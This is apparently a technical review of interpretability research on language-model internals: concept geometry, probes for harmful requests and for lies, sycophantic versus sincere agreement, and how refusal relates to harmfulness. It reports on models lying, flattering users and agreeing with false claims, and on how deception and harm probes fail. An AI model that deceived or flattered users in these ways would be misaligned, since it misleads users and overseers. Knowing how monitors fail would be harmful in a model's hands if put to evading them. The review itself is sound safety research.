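The vector for "mammal" should equal the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it. The vector for "bird" should have the same animal part but a different second part, so the "mammal" and "bird" vectors stay similar. Sibling categories should form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Measurements in Gemma 2B fitted these predictions.

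Critics replied that almost any set of words would produce the same geometry. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with emotions and with random lists of words, such as one beginning "toaster", "penguin", "jelly". Both produced the same right angles and polytopes, and joy appeared to lie at a right angle to sadness instead of opposite it. A fuller 2025 critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

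Chance alone can't explain the right angle between "animal" and "mammal minus animal", because the animal vector is part of both. If the animal and mammal vectors were unrelated and equally long, the cosine of that angle would be −1/√2, or about −0.71, rather than the zero of a right angle. When Park and colleagues paired each category with a random parent, the cosines were far from zero.

But there is another trivial explanation. Suppose all the word vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. If a parent category has n words and a child category contains k of them, the dot product of their vectors is k × (1/n) × (1/k) = 1/n, which is also the squared length of the parent's vector. The difference between the child's and parent's vectors is therefore at right angles to the parent's vector whatever the words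 mean, because the parent's list contains all the child's words.

In a reply to the critics, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. One shuffled the word vectors, so that a child category might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent those three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained, as the calculation predicts. The researchers then estimated every category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The shuffled vectors now had cosines of around −0.2, which is far from a right angle, since cosines between random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.022. The real vectors kept their right angles, which is good evidence that the geometry depends on meaning.

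The reply is less convincing on emotions. Park re-estimated the vectors and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, and 0.68 between sadness and "sadness minus joy". The 0.68 is close to the 0.71 expected if joy and sadness were unrelated vectors of equal length. The 0.22 is positive and well above chance, so the critics were right that this method does not represent opposite emotions as opposite directions. The polytopes are also weak evidence, because a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form the corners of a polytope.

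Park and colleagues also found that adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.13, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. Individual reptile and mammal pairs still shifted, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The size of each change follows directly from the output vectors, whatever text the model is reading, so the experiment only measures their geometry again and doesn't test how earlier layers use it.

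A later explanation needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to occur near each other in text. They fitted the strength of this tendency, after correcting for how common each word is, as

f(distance) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235 × distance)

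In an idealised version of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words, f gives the dot products of the word vectors. Dividing f by its value at distance zero gives cosines of 0.29 for "bird" and "animal" (one step apart), 0.08 for "bird" and "fish" (two steps) and 0.007 for "bird" and "tree" (four steps). Nava and Wyart proved that in this model the largest directions of variation split broad branches first and finer ones later, much as in Saxe's theory. They also found this pattern in word2vec itself and in Gemma 2B.

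The hierarchical structure appears to be real, to have only approximate right angles, and to come from ordinary word statistics. It favours the view that related concepts stay close, since "bird" remains more similar to "fish" than to "tree".

### Probes that learn the dataset

Tests of probes often lack a baseline of harmless prompts that look like the harmful ones, much as the geometry dispute lacked a shuffled vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that their probes wrongly flagged many harmless XSTest questions. They also tested malicious-prompt probes on collections the probes had not seen. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on, but detected only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

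To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of the results correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions so they no longer resembled the originals, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100% on two collections.

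The probes had learned the style of the malicious collections. The models themselves did much better, correctly classifying 96.5 to 100% of prompts when asked directly whether the prompts were safe. The failure therefore comes from the probes and their training data, and doesn't show that the models can't tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the representations along their principal components. Malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites fell in the same region, as expected if related requests stay close, but such a plot can't rule out a narrow direction that separates them. In the example with averages at 10c ± 0.5u, harmfulness would disappear from the plot if topic and style varied by more than 0.5 on either side.

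The 0.5% figure also exaggerates the failure because HarmBench contains only malicious prompts. The figure therefore depends on the threshold the probe learned from other data and doesn't measure how well the probe ranks malicious prompts against harmless ones.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead. They used 13 benchmarks and three open models, and tested each probe on a benchmark they had left out of its training data. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Adding a short instruction after each prompt that told the model to classify it raised the AUROC to 0.91.

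On average across the benchmarks, that instruction raised AUROC by 0.038 for Llama and 0.032 for Gemma 4, but by only 0.006 for Qwen3.5, which was already near the maximum. An instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as one with "malicious" and "benign". In Gemma, malicious prompts from different sources lay along scattered directions without the instruction. Adding it brought them closer to a shared direction, and AUROC on a source the probe was not trained on rose from 0.74 to 0.93. So how separate two concepts look can depend on the task the model is about to perform.

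David and Fomin ranked the malicious prompts from every benchmark against the same pool of harmless prompts, which did not match them in wording. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Good transfer between benchmarks is useful for a monitor, but it does not show whether the probes could distinguish a request to kill a person from a request to kill a computer process.

### Harmfulness through the training of OLMo 3

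Even a probe that transfers well may detect something that was there before training. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), Maruyama and Pace checked for this problem in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model. They studied seven categories of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category and checkpoint, they computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 15 from 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 everyday instructions.

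With random weights, these directions already had an AUROC of around 0.9. The model had learned nothing, so the directions could only reflect differences between the collections, such as which words they used. The researchers then changed the test data in several ways:

| Test data | AUROC early in training |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same collections | Around 0.9 with random weights |
| Both kinds of prompt reworded to avoid the original vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, still near the ceiling for violence and privacy |
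| Different collections of harmful and harmless prompts | High at some early checkpoints, with irregular jumps |
| Harmful prompts and harmless rewrites with the same structure | Near 0.5 with random weights, then a mostly steady rise |
| The same harmless rewrites, rephrased | High again at some early checkpoints |

The untrained model scored close to chance only when the harmless examples were rewrites with unchanged structure, taken from Wang and colleagues' "bomb" and "bread" experiment. Rephrasing those rewrites introduced a difference in style, and the early scores rose again. Scores on the structurally matched data rose during training, which is the study's best evidence that training itself makes harmful requests separable from similar harmless ones.

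A single run with random labels is a poor control. The researchers shuffled the labels "safe" and "unsafe" 20 times, computed a direction each time and scored it on the correctly labelled test data. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the scores varied much more at late checkpoints, where single runs could score very high or very low. Once a model has a few strong directions of variation, a small imbalance in the random labels can happen to line up with one of them.

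Maruyama and Pace also measured the cosines between the seven directions. Most of the change came before step 100,000, and the pattern was fairly stable afterwards. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a close group, privacy stayed furthest away, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Training did not merge the categories into one direction or spread them evenly.

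That stability fits the idea that broad structure forms early and persists, but the cosines are hard to interpret. All seven directions start from the average of the same kind of harmless prompt, so they share a component even if the harms have nothing in common. If two harm averages and the harmless average were three unrelated vectors of equal length, the two harm directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The shared component may be one reason part of the pattern was visible with random weights.

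The largest change in the directions came at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies. It appeared in all seven categories and lasted through the later stages of training. Privacy and hate speech also moved somewhat closer to the general direction for harm. Maruyama and Pace could not say how many steps separate the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning, so the change may look more sudden than it was. A change of direction also does not mean wider separation, since training may have rotated the whole space.

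The variance within clusters fell by several orders of magnitude during pretraining. The trend was almost the same for harmful and harmless prompts, and the distances between their averages also shrank early. The study doesn't combine distance and spread into d′, so part of this change could be rescaling.

Finally, the researchers steered the finished chat model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a question set that was half harmful and half harmless. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its replies incoherent, and adjusting the directions' length did not make them control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest but predictable effects. Directions taken after fine-tuning raised refusals sharply, even at low strength.

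A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 at random weights had no useful influence on behaviour, and AUROC within the same collections did not reveal the difference. Adding the later directions could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered it only a little. Harmfulness seems to be one of several things that determine whether the model refuses.

### Lies, honest errors and role-play

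Lie detection shows what happens when a whole class of examples is missing from the test. A model can produce a false statement for several reasons:

| Case | Statement is false | Differs from the model's neutral answer | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, honest answer | No | No | No |
| Honest error | Yes | No | No |
| Open role-play as a flat-earther | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

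A test set with only the first and last rows can't distinguish a probe for lies from a probe for falsehood. Adding honest errors shows whether the probe detects falsehood or disagreement with the model's own view, and adding role-play shows whether it detects that disagreement or an intent to mislead.

*Position* (2026), a paper that asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, found that published deception probes often raise false alarms on role-play and other tasks that involve no intent to deceive the user. It tested the probes on sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, characters with limited knowledge such as a medieval peasant, and translations of deceptive lines.

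von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a related test with the opposite aim. They wanted a probe to flag the false statements of a role-played conspiracy theorist, because a user who reads them may be misled whatever the reason behind them. A probe for falsehood would pass their test and fail the one in *Position*, so a probe's score means little until the researcher has said which row of the table it should detect.

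Their dataset of 8,916 responses from three models pairs correct answers from the ordinary assistant with false answers from 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer came after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. In the second, both answers came after the same role-play instructions. In the third, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, when the answer to 7 + 6 had to be given in square brackets, the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong one was "[11]". The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than correct ones.

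| What the probe learned from | Own instructions | Same instructions | Formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

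The four earlier probes have almost equal scores in the first column. The second column separates those that depended on the instructions from those that didn't, and the third shows that all four fail to distinguish truth from following instructions. The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the formatting rule is unsurprising because its training data includes correct answers that disobey an order. Its score on the role-play answers is better evidence because the training data contained no role-play characters.

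A probe can pass the known tests and still confuse concepts that those tests don't cover. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and on two others, which controlled for how likely an answer was and for what a character privately believed. But its AUROC on role-play answers under the same instructions was 0.17.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that probes built from honest and dishonest instructions detect the intent to deceive. The evidence is that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions, here to tell a particular kind of lie) explains 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training data explains only 2.5%.

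The probes would produce the same numbers if they were only detecting the instructions. A test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) favours this explanation. Such probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the reply made no claim and so could not be a lie. They did not rank actual lies consistently when tested on the model's own replies in a game.

To identify honest errors, we need to know what the model says when nothing pushes it towards a particular answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a multiple-choice question ten times in neutral terms and keeps it only if all ten answers agree. It then adds a hint that presses the model to switch, and asks up to 16 times to collect one answer that matches the neutral one and one that doesn't. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. A model that is consistently wrong counts as honest when it repeats its mistake.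 Because the hint comes before both answers, its presence doesn't reveal which one is labelled honest. Work on sycophancy directions needs the same control.

### What a claim of separation should pass

To show that two concepts are separable, a study needs matched pairs and new data. Claims that training separated them, that it repelled them or that the model uses the distinction need more:

- **Matched pairs:** The two inputs should share their topic, length, grammar and source, so that a classifier that only counts words does little better than guessing. The study should report d′ or another measure that includes spread.
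- **An untrained baseline:** The same measurement on random weights shows how much of the separation comes from the input. For a claim about fine-tuning, the baseline is the last checkpoint before it.
- **Unrelated pairs:** For a claim of repulsion, the study should also measure the distance between unrelated concepts that call for different outputs, such as the person request and a bread recipe.
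- **Transfer to new data:** A direction from one collection should rank matched pairs from another. For a working detector, the threshold has to transfer too.
- **A causal test:** Steering along the direction should change the behaviour in question more than a random direction of the same length does, and the replies should stay coherent.

Of the studies above, Maruyama and Pace's comes closest, because it used structurally matched prompts, a model with random weights, new collections and steering. It can show that training made harmful requests easier to distinguish from similar harmless ones, but it can't show that the model pushes the two apart, because it did not measure how far apart unrelated concepts lie.

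## Sincere and sycophantic agreement

A chatbot can use the same sentence to agree with a user's false claim that 18 − 12 is 5 and with the correct claim that it is 6. To tell sycophantic agreement from sincere agreement, a monitor has to check whether the claim is true or what the model would have answered without it.

An intervention that doesn't separate sycophantic from sincere agreement suppresses truthful agreement too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B along the difference-in-means direction from "yes" answers to "no" answers. On some topics, the unsteered model agreed with whatever the user said, for example that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. Steering cut this kind of agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with scientific facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed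 with both kinds of statement about equally often.

### A grid of agreement and truth

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether models represent the two kinds of agreement differently. They sorted replies into a grid:

| | Reply is correct | Reply is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Sincere agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
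| Model disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A wrong reply is evidence of sycophancy only if the model would otherwise answer correctly, so the researchers kept only questions that the model answered reliably when asked neutrally. It had to give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next-best answer and produce it in at least 80% of 50 random samples. The questions came from nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements about topics such as cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Some replies also flattered the user, which let the researchers study sycophantic praise as a third behaviour.

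The researchers wrote the replies into the datasets because an unsteered model almost never gives a sycophantic answer to questions this easy. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction between replies that show it and all other replies, using representations from the last token of the finished reply. In Llama 3.3 70B, directions from that token had an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on common factual claims, while directions from two tokens earlier scored only 0.68 and 0.56.

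### The directions split in the middle layers

The study covers five chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and its main results come from Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. On arithmetic, the AUROC for each kind of agreement was between 0.6 and 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

The early scores do not show that the model distinguishes sincere from sycophantic agreement. In a balanced grid, a direction that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above all disagreement and level with sincere agreement, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier recognised almost every disagreement but mistook 42% of sycophantic replies for sincere ones and 51% of sincere replies for sycophantic ones. In late layers, these errors fell to 7% and 6%.

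The cosines between the directions show the same pattern. To get one direction per behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues took the main component of the directions from all nine datasets. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the sincere and sycophantic directions was about 0.99 in the early layers. It began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose partway back after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The other four models showed the same early overlap and later split.

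The researchers then tested whether each behaviour could change on its own. Adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.63 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the other two behaviours by at most 1.02 points. Steering with the sincere direction changed sincere agreement by 8.67 points and the others by at most 0.40. These effects began around layer 20. Sincere steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed sincere agreement by 7.55 points and another behaviour by 2.20.

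In a second test, they removed one behaviour's directions from the representations and checked whether the others were still detectable. Removing the sycophantic directions lowered the AUROC for sycophantic agreement to between 0.44 and 0.55. Removing the sincere directions impaired detection of sycophantic agreement in the first ten layers but not in later ones. Steering one behaviour remained selective after they removed the directions of the other two.

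The effects were much weaker on two existing benchmarks. On questions from SycophancyEval, which are harder and which the researchers did not filter by whether the model knew the answer, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic direction at a much greater strength lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 percentage points and with true claims by 0.2. Adding the sincere direction raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with misinformation by 0.9.

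SYCON-Bench tests whether a model keeps challenging a false assumption over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model stop challenging it 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the sincere direction. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic direction and 0.10 with the sincere one.

### A truth signal could produce the same geometry

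Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sincere and sycophantic agreement have separate representations. But a simpler arrangement could produce the same cosines, because the two kinds of agreement in their grid differ only in whether the user's claim is true.

Suppose the model has one signal for agreement, with strength a, and another for the truth of the user's claim, with strength t. The two signals lie at right angles and simply add up. Relative to the overall average, the four kinds of reply then have these positions:

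| Reply | User's claim | Agreement signal | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere agreement | True | +a/2 | +t/2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | False | +a/2 | −t/2 |
| Correct disagreement | False | −a/2 | −t/2 |
| Incorrect disagreement | True | −a/2 | +t/2 |

If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from any position just multiplies it by 4/3, because the positions sum to zero. The sincere direction is therefore parallel to (a, t) and the sycophantic direction to (a, −t), which gives

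cosine = (a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

When the truth signal t is 0.07 times the agreement signal a, the cosine between the two directions is 0.99, and when t is 0.93 times a, the cosine is 0.07. A truth signal that becomes almost as strong as the agreement signal by the middle layers would therefore be enough to split the directions, without a dedicated sycophancy feature. If the truth signal then weakened relative to the agreement signal, the directions would move back together, as they do after layer 30. This calculation is an illustration rather than a fit to the data, because the published cosines combine nine datasets and real signals may not simply add up.

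The same example shows why a low cosine here does not indicate repulsion. With a = 1 and t = 0.93, sincere and sycophantic agreement are 0.93 apart, slightly closer than sycophantic agreement is to correct disagreement. Unrelated directions in a large layer are also nearly at right angles, so their cosines are low without any repulsion.

### How far steering and removal answer this

The removal test gives almost the same result whether or not the model has a sycophancy feature. In the two-signal example, removing the sincere direction leaves only the direction at right angles to it. With t = 0.93, sycophantic agreement scores 0.68 on what remains, sincere agreement and correct disagreement score 0, and incorrect disagreement scores −0.68. Sycophantic agreement still ranks highest and is easy to detect. With t = 0.07, sycophantic agreement scores only 0.07, which a little noise would hide.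 This matches the damage the researchers saw in early layers.

The two-signal account has a harder time explaining why sycophantic agreement was still detectable after the researchers removed every direction they had found across the datasets. If the ratio of truth to agreement varied between datasets, those directions would span both signals, and removing them would have made sycophantic agreement undetectable too. Either the ratio is nearly constant or the model represents something beyond these two signals.

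The main steering results have a different weakness. Steering with a single direction for general agreement could look selective whether the direction was added or subtracted. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so sincere agreement was at its maximum and sycophantic agreement was near zero. Adding the direction could therefore increase only sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it could reduce only sincere agreement.

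SycophancyEval is less affected by these limits, because the model often agreed with false claims before steering. The selectivity there is better evidence that the two directions do different things, but the effects are small. A truth signal could also contribute to this selectivity, because adding the direction (a, −t) pushes the model towards agreeing and towards treating the claim as false. These effects could cancel on a true claim, while the push towards agreement could dominate on a claim that the model already represents as false.

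### Evidence for and against a truth signal

If ordinary truth explains the difference, a probe trained on plain true and false statements should also separate sincere from sycophantic agreement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using a model's own replies. They asked science and mathematics questions neutrally, then repeated them with a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. Each pair used the same question and user biography. In one version the user suggested the model's original answer and the model kept it, and in the other the user suggested a different answer and the model switched to it.

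The probes mostly failed on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.62 in the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.59 in that of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on the sycophancy pairs themselves, however, scored above 0.95 in the larger model. The failure counts against the simplest version of the truth-signal account, but a shared signal is still possible, because one probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study worked well on each of them. The model also replied by naming a lettered option, and it may represent the truth of "(D)" differently from the truth of a written-out fact.

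Before chat training, the same probes scored 0.74 in both Llama models. Ying and colleagues conclude that later training pushes sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. As with the harmfulness directions in OLMo 3, a change of direction does not show wider separation. In two Qwen models, the change appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly. The results also give a reason for caution about cosines, since ordinary cosines between probes explained 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while cosines weighted by how much the data vary in each direction explained 98%.

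*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) presents stronger evidence for a shared truth signal. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, in twelve open models. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between prompts in which a user asks whether a right answer is correct and prompts in which the user asks about a wrong one, then ranked them again using isolated true and false statements. Between 40 and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, and the heads' directions for the two tasks had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. Probes trained on the user prompts separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in the smallest.

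Pandey reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has replied, and contrasts true with false claims whether or not the model goes on to agree. Ying and colleagues instead used pairs that contrast actual replies. A model could represent a user's claim as false while reading it and then represent its own sycophantic reply differently.

It is less clear how models use the shared heads. Switching them off in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In Qwen3 8B, switching them off lowered sycophantic agreement by 61 points. That model's accuracy was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so the unchanged score is not evidence that factual judgement survived.

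The grid itself allows a sharper test. Subtracting sycophantic from sincere agreement gives the difference between true and false claims when the model agrees. Subtracting correct from incorrect disagreement gives the same difference when it disagrees. If agreement and truth simply add up, the two results are equal:

leftover = (sincere agreement − sycophantic agreement) − (incorrect disagreement − correct disagreement) = 0

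A leftover well above noise would show that the model represents something that depends on the combination. That something might still be just a signal that the reply is false, since incorrect disagreement is false too. To rule this out, researchers could measure the same signal in false replies that no user had suggested, remove it, and check whether anything is left.

The test should also include questions that the model consistently gets wrong. The knowledge filter excludes these, so the model's own view always matches the truth. On such questions, agreeing with a false claim would be sincere, and giving in to a true one would be sycophantic. Adding them would show whether the directions depend on the facts or on the model's own view.

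### Where the user's opinion takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and presented it as the user's belief. Seven models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, but phrasing the belief as "I believe" produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than "they believe".

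The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's representation to see which answer scores higher there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right nor the wrong answer stood out in the first ten layers. After that, the right answer began to score higher if the user had given no opinion. If the user had given a wrong opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and the user's answer overtook it around layer 19.

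Wang and colleagues could also induce or suppress sycophancy by copying representations between runs with and without the opinion, a technique called activation patching. But in Llama they patched layer 32, the last layer, where copying a representation comes close to copying the answer, so the Llama result gives little evidence about where the opinion first has its effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found an earlier stage that the logit lens misses. They compared two ways to change a model's answer, for example from D to B. In one, the user stated a wrong opinion. In the other, the user gave no opinion, but the researchers swapped the labels on the two options, which made B correct. They then copied representations of the last prompt token from a normal run into each altered run, one layer at a time.

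In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to restore the original answer around layer 12 when the user gave an opinion, but only at layer 17 when the labels had changed. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. A small set of early "opinion heads" carries it there. Probes could read the user's suggested answer, but not the correct one, from these heads' output. Switching off a few of them removed most sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads shared this role.

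The researchers then measured the effect of each early head with other kinds of user message. The table compares these effects with those for the original format, in which the user names a lettered option.

| User's message | Correlation of head effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an open question | 0.85 | 8 |
| A wrong answer, after the model has already answered correctly | 0.73 | 8 |
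| A description of the wrong option that shares no words with it | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?", with no alternative | 0.27 | 4 |

When a user asks only "Are you sure?", the model has no alternative answer to adopt. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, which suggests that they suppress it. The grid covers only claims that name an answer, so its directions may not apply to this form of sycophancy.

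The opinion heads don't settle the question about truth either, because they carry what the user thinks, which may be right or wrong. Switching them off does little harm in these experiments because Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. When the user knows more than the model, switching them off would discard useful information.

### Giving in and changing one's mind

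Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question correctly, a user pressed for a wrong answer without giving a reason, and the model gave in on 70.5% of these questions. When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer, and it used the evidence to correct 60.7% of these answers.

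Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. In the most extreme case, on a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but also corrected itself 53.7 points less often. Training on both goals at once helped, but each of the four models still showed a trade-off on at least one of the four datasets.

The two behaviours also shared many neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions were positively aligned. Both behaviours involve replacing an earlier answer, so a general signal for changing an answer would produce this overlap, much as a general agreement signal explains the early layers in the grid. In some models, Ma and colleagues could control the behaviours slightly more selectively by first making the two steering directions orthogonal.

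*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. It compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by a user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Methods that reduced deference to the user also reduced reliance on the source, and the correlation between the two drops was 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones.

The link between sycophancy and self-correction may depend partly on how much a model can write before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the two rose and fell together when models could not finish reasoning. When models had enough room, they no longer did, and self-correction became the larger effect. A model might therefore distinguish good reasons from mere pressure as it reasons, even if the two look alike at the start.

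### Opinions and praise

When a user says that cats are better than dogs, we can't use facts to judge whether a model's agreement is sincere or sycophantic. One alternative is to check whether the model also agrees with the opposite view. Buchan found that Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually rejected the reverse claim, so its agreement seems to reflect a stable preference rather than sycophancy. The lower of the two agreement rates for a topic predicted how strongly steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones.

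Representations of sycophantic and factual agreement also overlapped less than those of two random halves of the agreeing replies. This is weak evidence for separate kinds of agreement, because six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of opinion, such as whether tea is better than coffee, so the lower overlap could reflect the difference between opinions and facts.

Another approach is to check whether the model abandons a position it has already taken. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) used conversations in which the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushes back. They trained probes to detect whether the model gave in, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation. The table shows the AUROC for each test.

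| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The steering directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma but −0.11 in Llama, so whether the two resemble each other seems to depend on the model. The distinction had some practical value in Llama, where steering with a separate direction for each kind cut sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions while most replies remained usable, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined direction. However, GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first reply, so it is hard to treat that reply as Gemma's or Llama's sincere view.

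Pandey also tested opinions. Many of the same heads were active, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with cosines below 0.14. The two-signal example offers a simple explanation. The factual direction compares true with false claims, so it would measure the truth signal. The opinion direction compares agreement with disagreement, so it would measure the agreement signal.

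Praise is even harder to judge, because whether it is deserved depends on the person and the work. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by having users introduce themselves as professors and ask trivial questions, so that calling them brilliant was always excessive. Their praise direction can therefore separate flattery from neutral remarks, but their data contain no deserved praise to compare with the flattery.

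## Harmful and harmless requests, refusal and compliance

Harmfulness is a property of a request, while refusal is something a model does. Safety training is meant to link the two, so most studies compare harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. A direction fitted to these two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Only the other two cells of this grid can show which:

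| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct refusal | Safety failure, for example after a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards) |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Correct compliance |

### Preference training as a classifier

Much safety training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the common training methods all estimate how much the preferred replies differ from the rejected ones. They use this to explain why a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts move apart during safety training.

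The argument starts from the implicit reward, which compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref:

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply and β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the reply more likely.

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) passes this reward through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and treats the result as the probability that the reply is a preferred one. Apart from a constant that BCO subtracts from the reward, the loss is:

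loss = −E₊[log σ(r)] − E₋[log(1 − σ(r))]

E₊ is the average over preferred replies and E₋ the average over rejected ones. This is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. It is lowest when σ(r) = p₊/(p₊ + p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of that reply among the preferred and the rejected replies. Its minimum is log 4 − 2·JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. If the distributions are identical, JS is 0 and the minimum loss is log 4, about 1.39. If they don't overlap, JS is log 2 and the minimum loss is 0.

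Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) has a simpler loss, again leaving out a constant shift in the reward:

loss = 1 − (E₊[σ(r)] − E₋[σ(r)])

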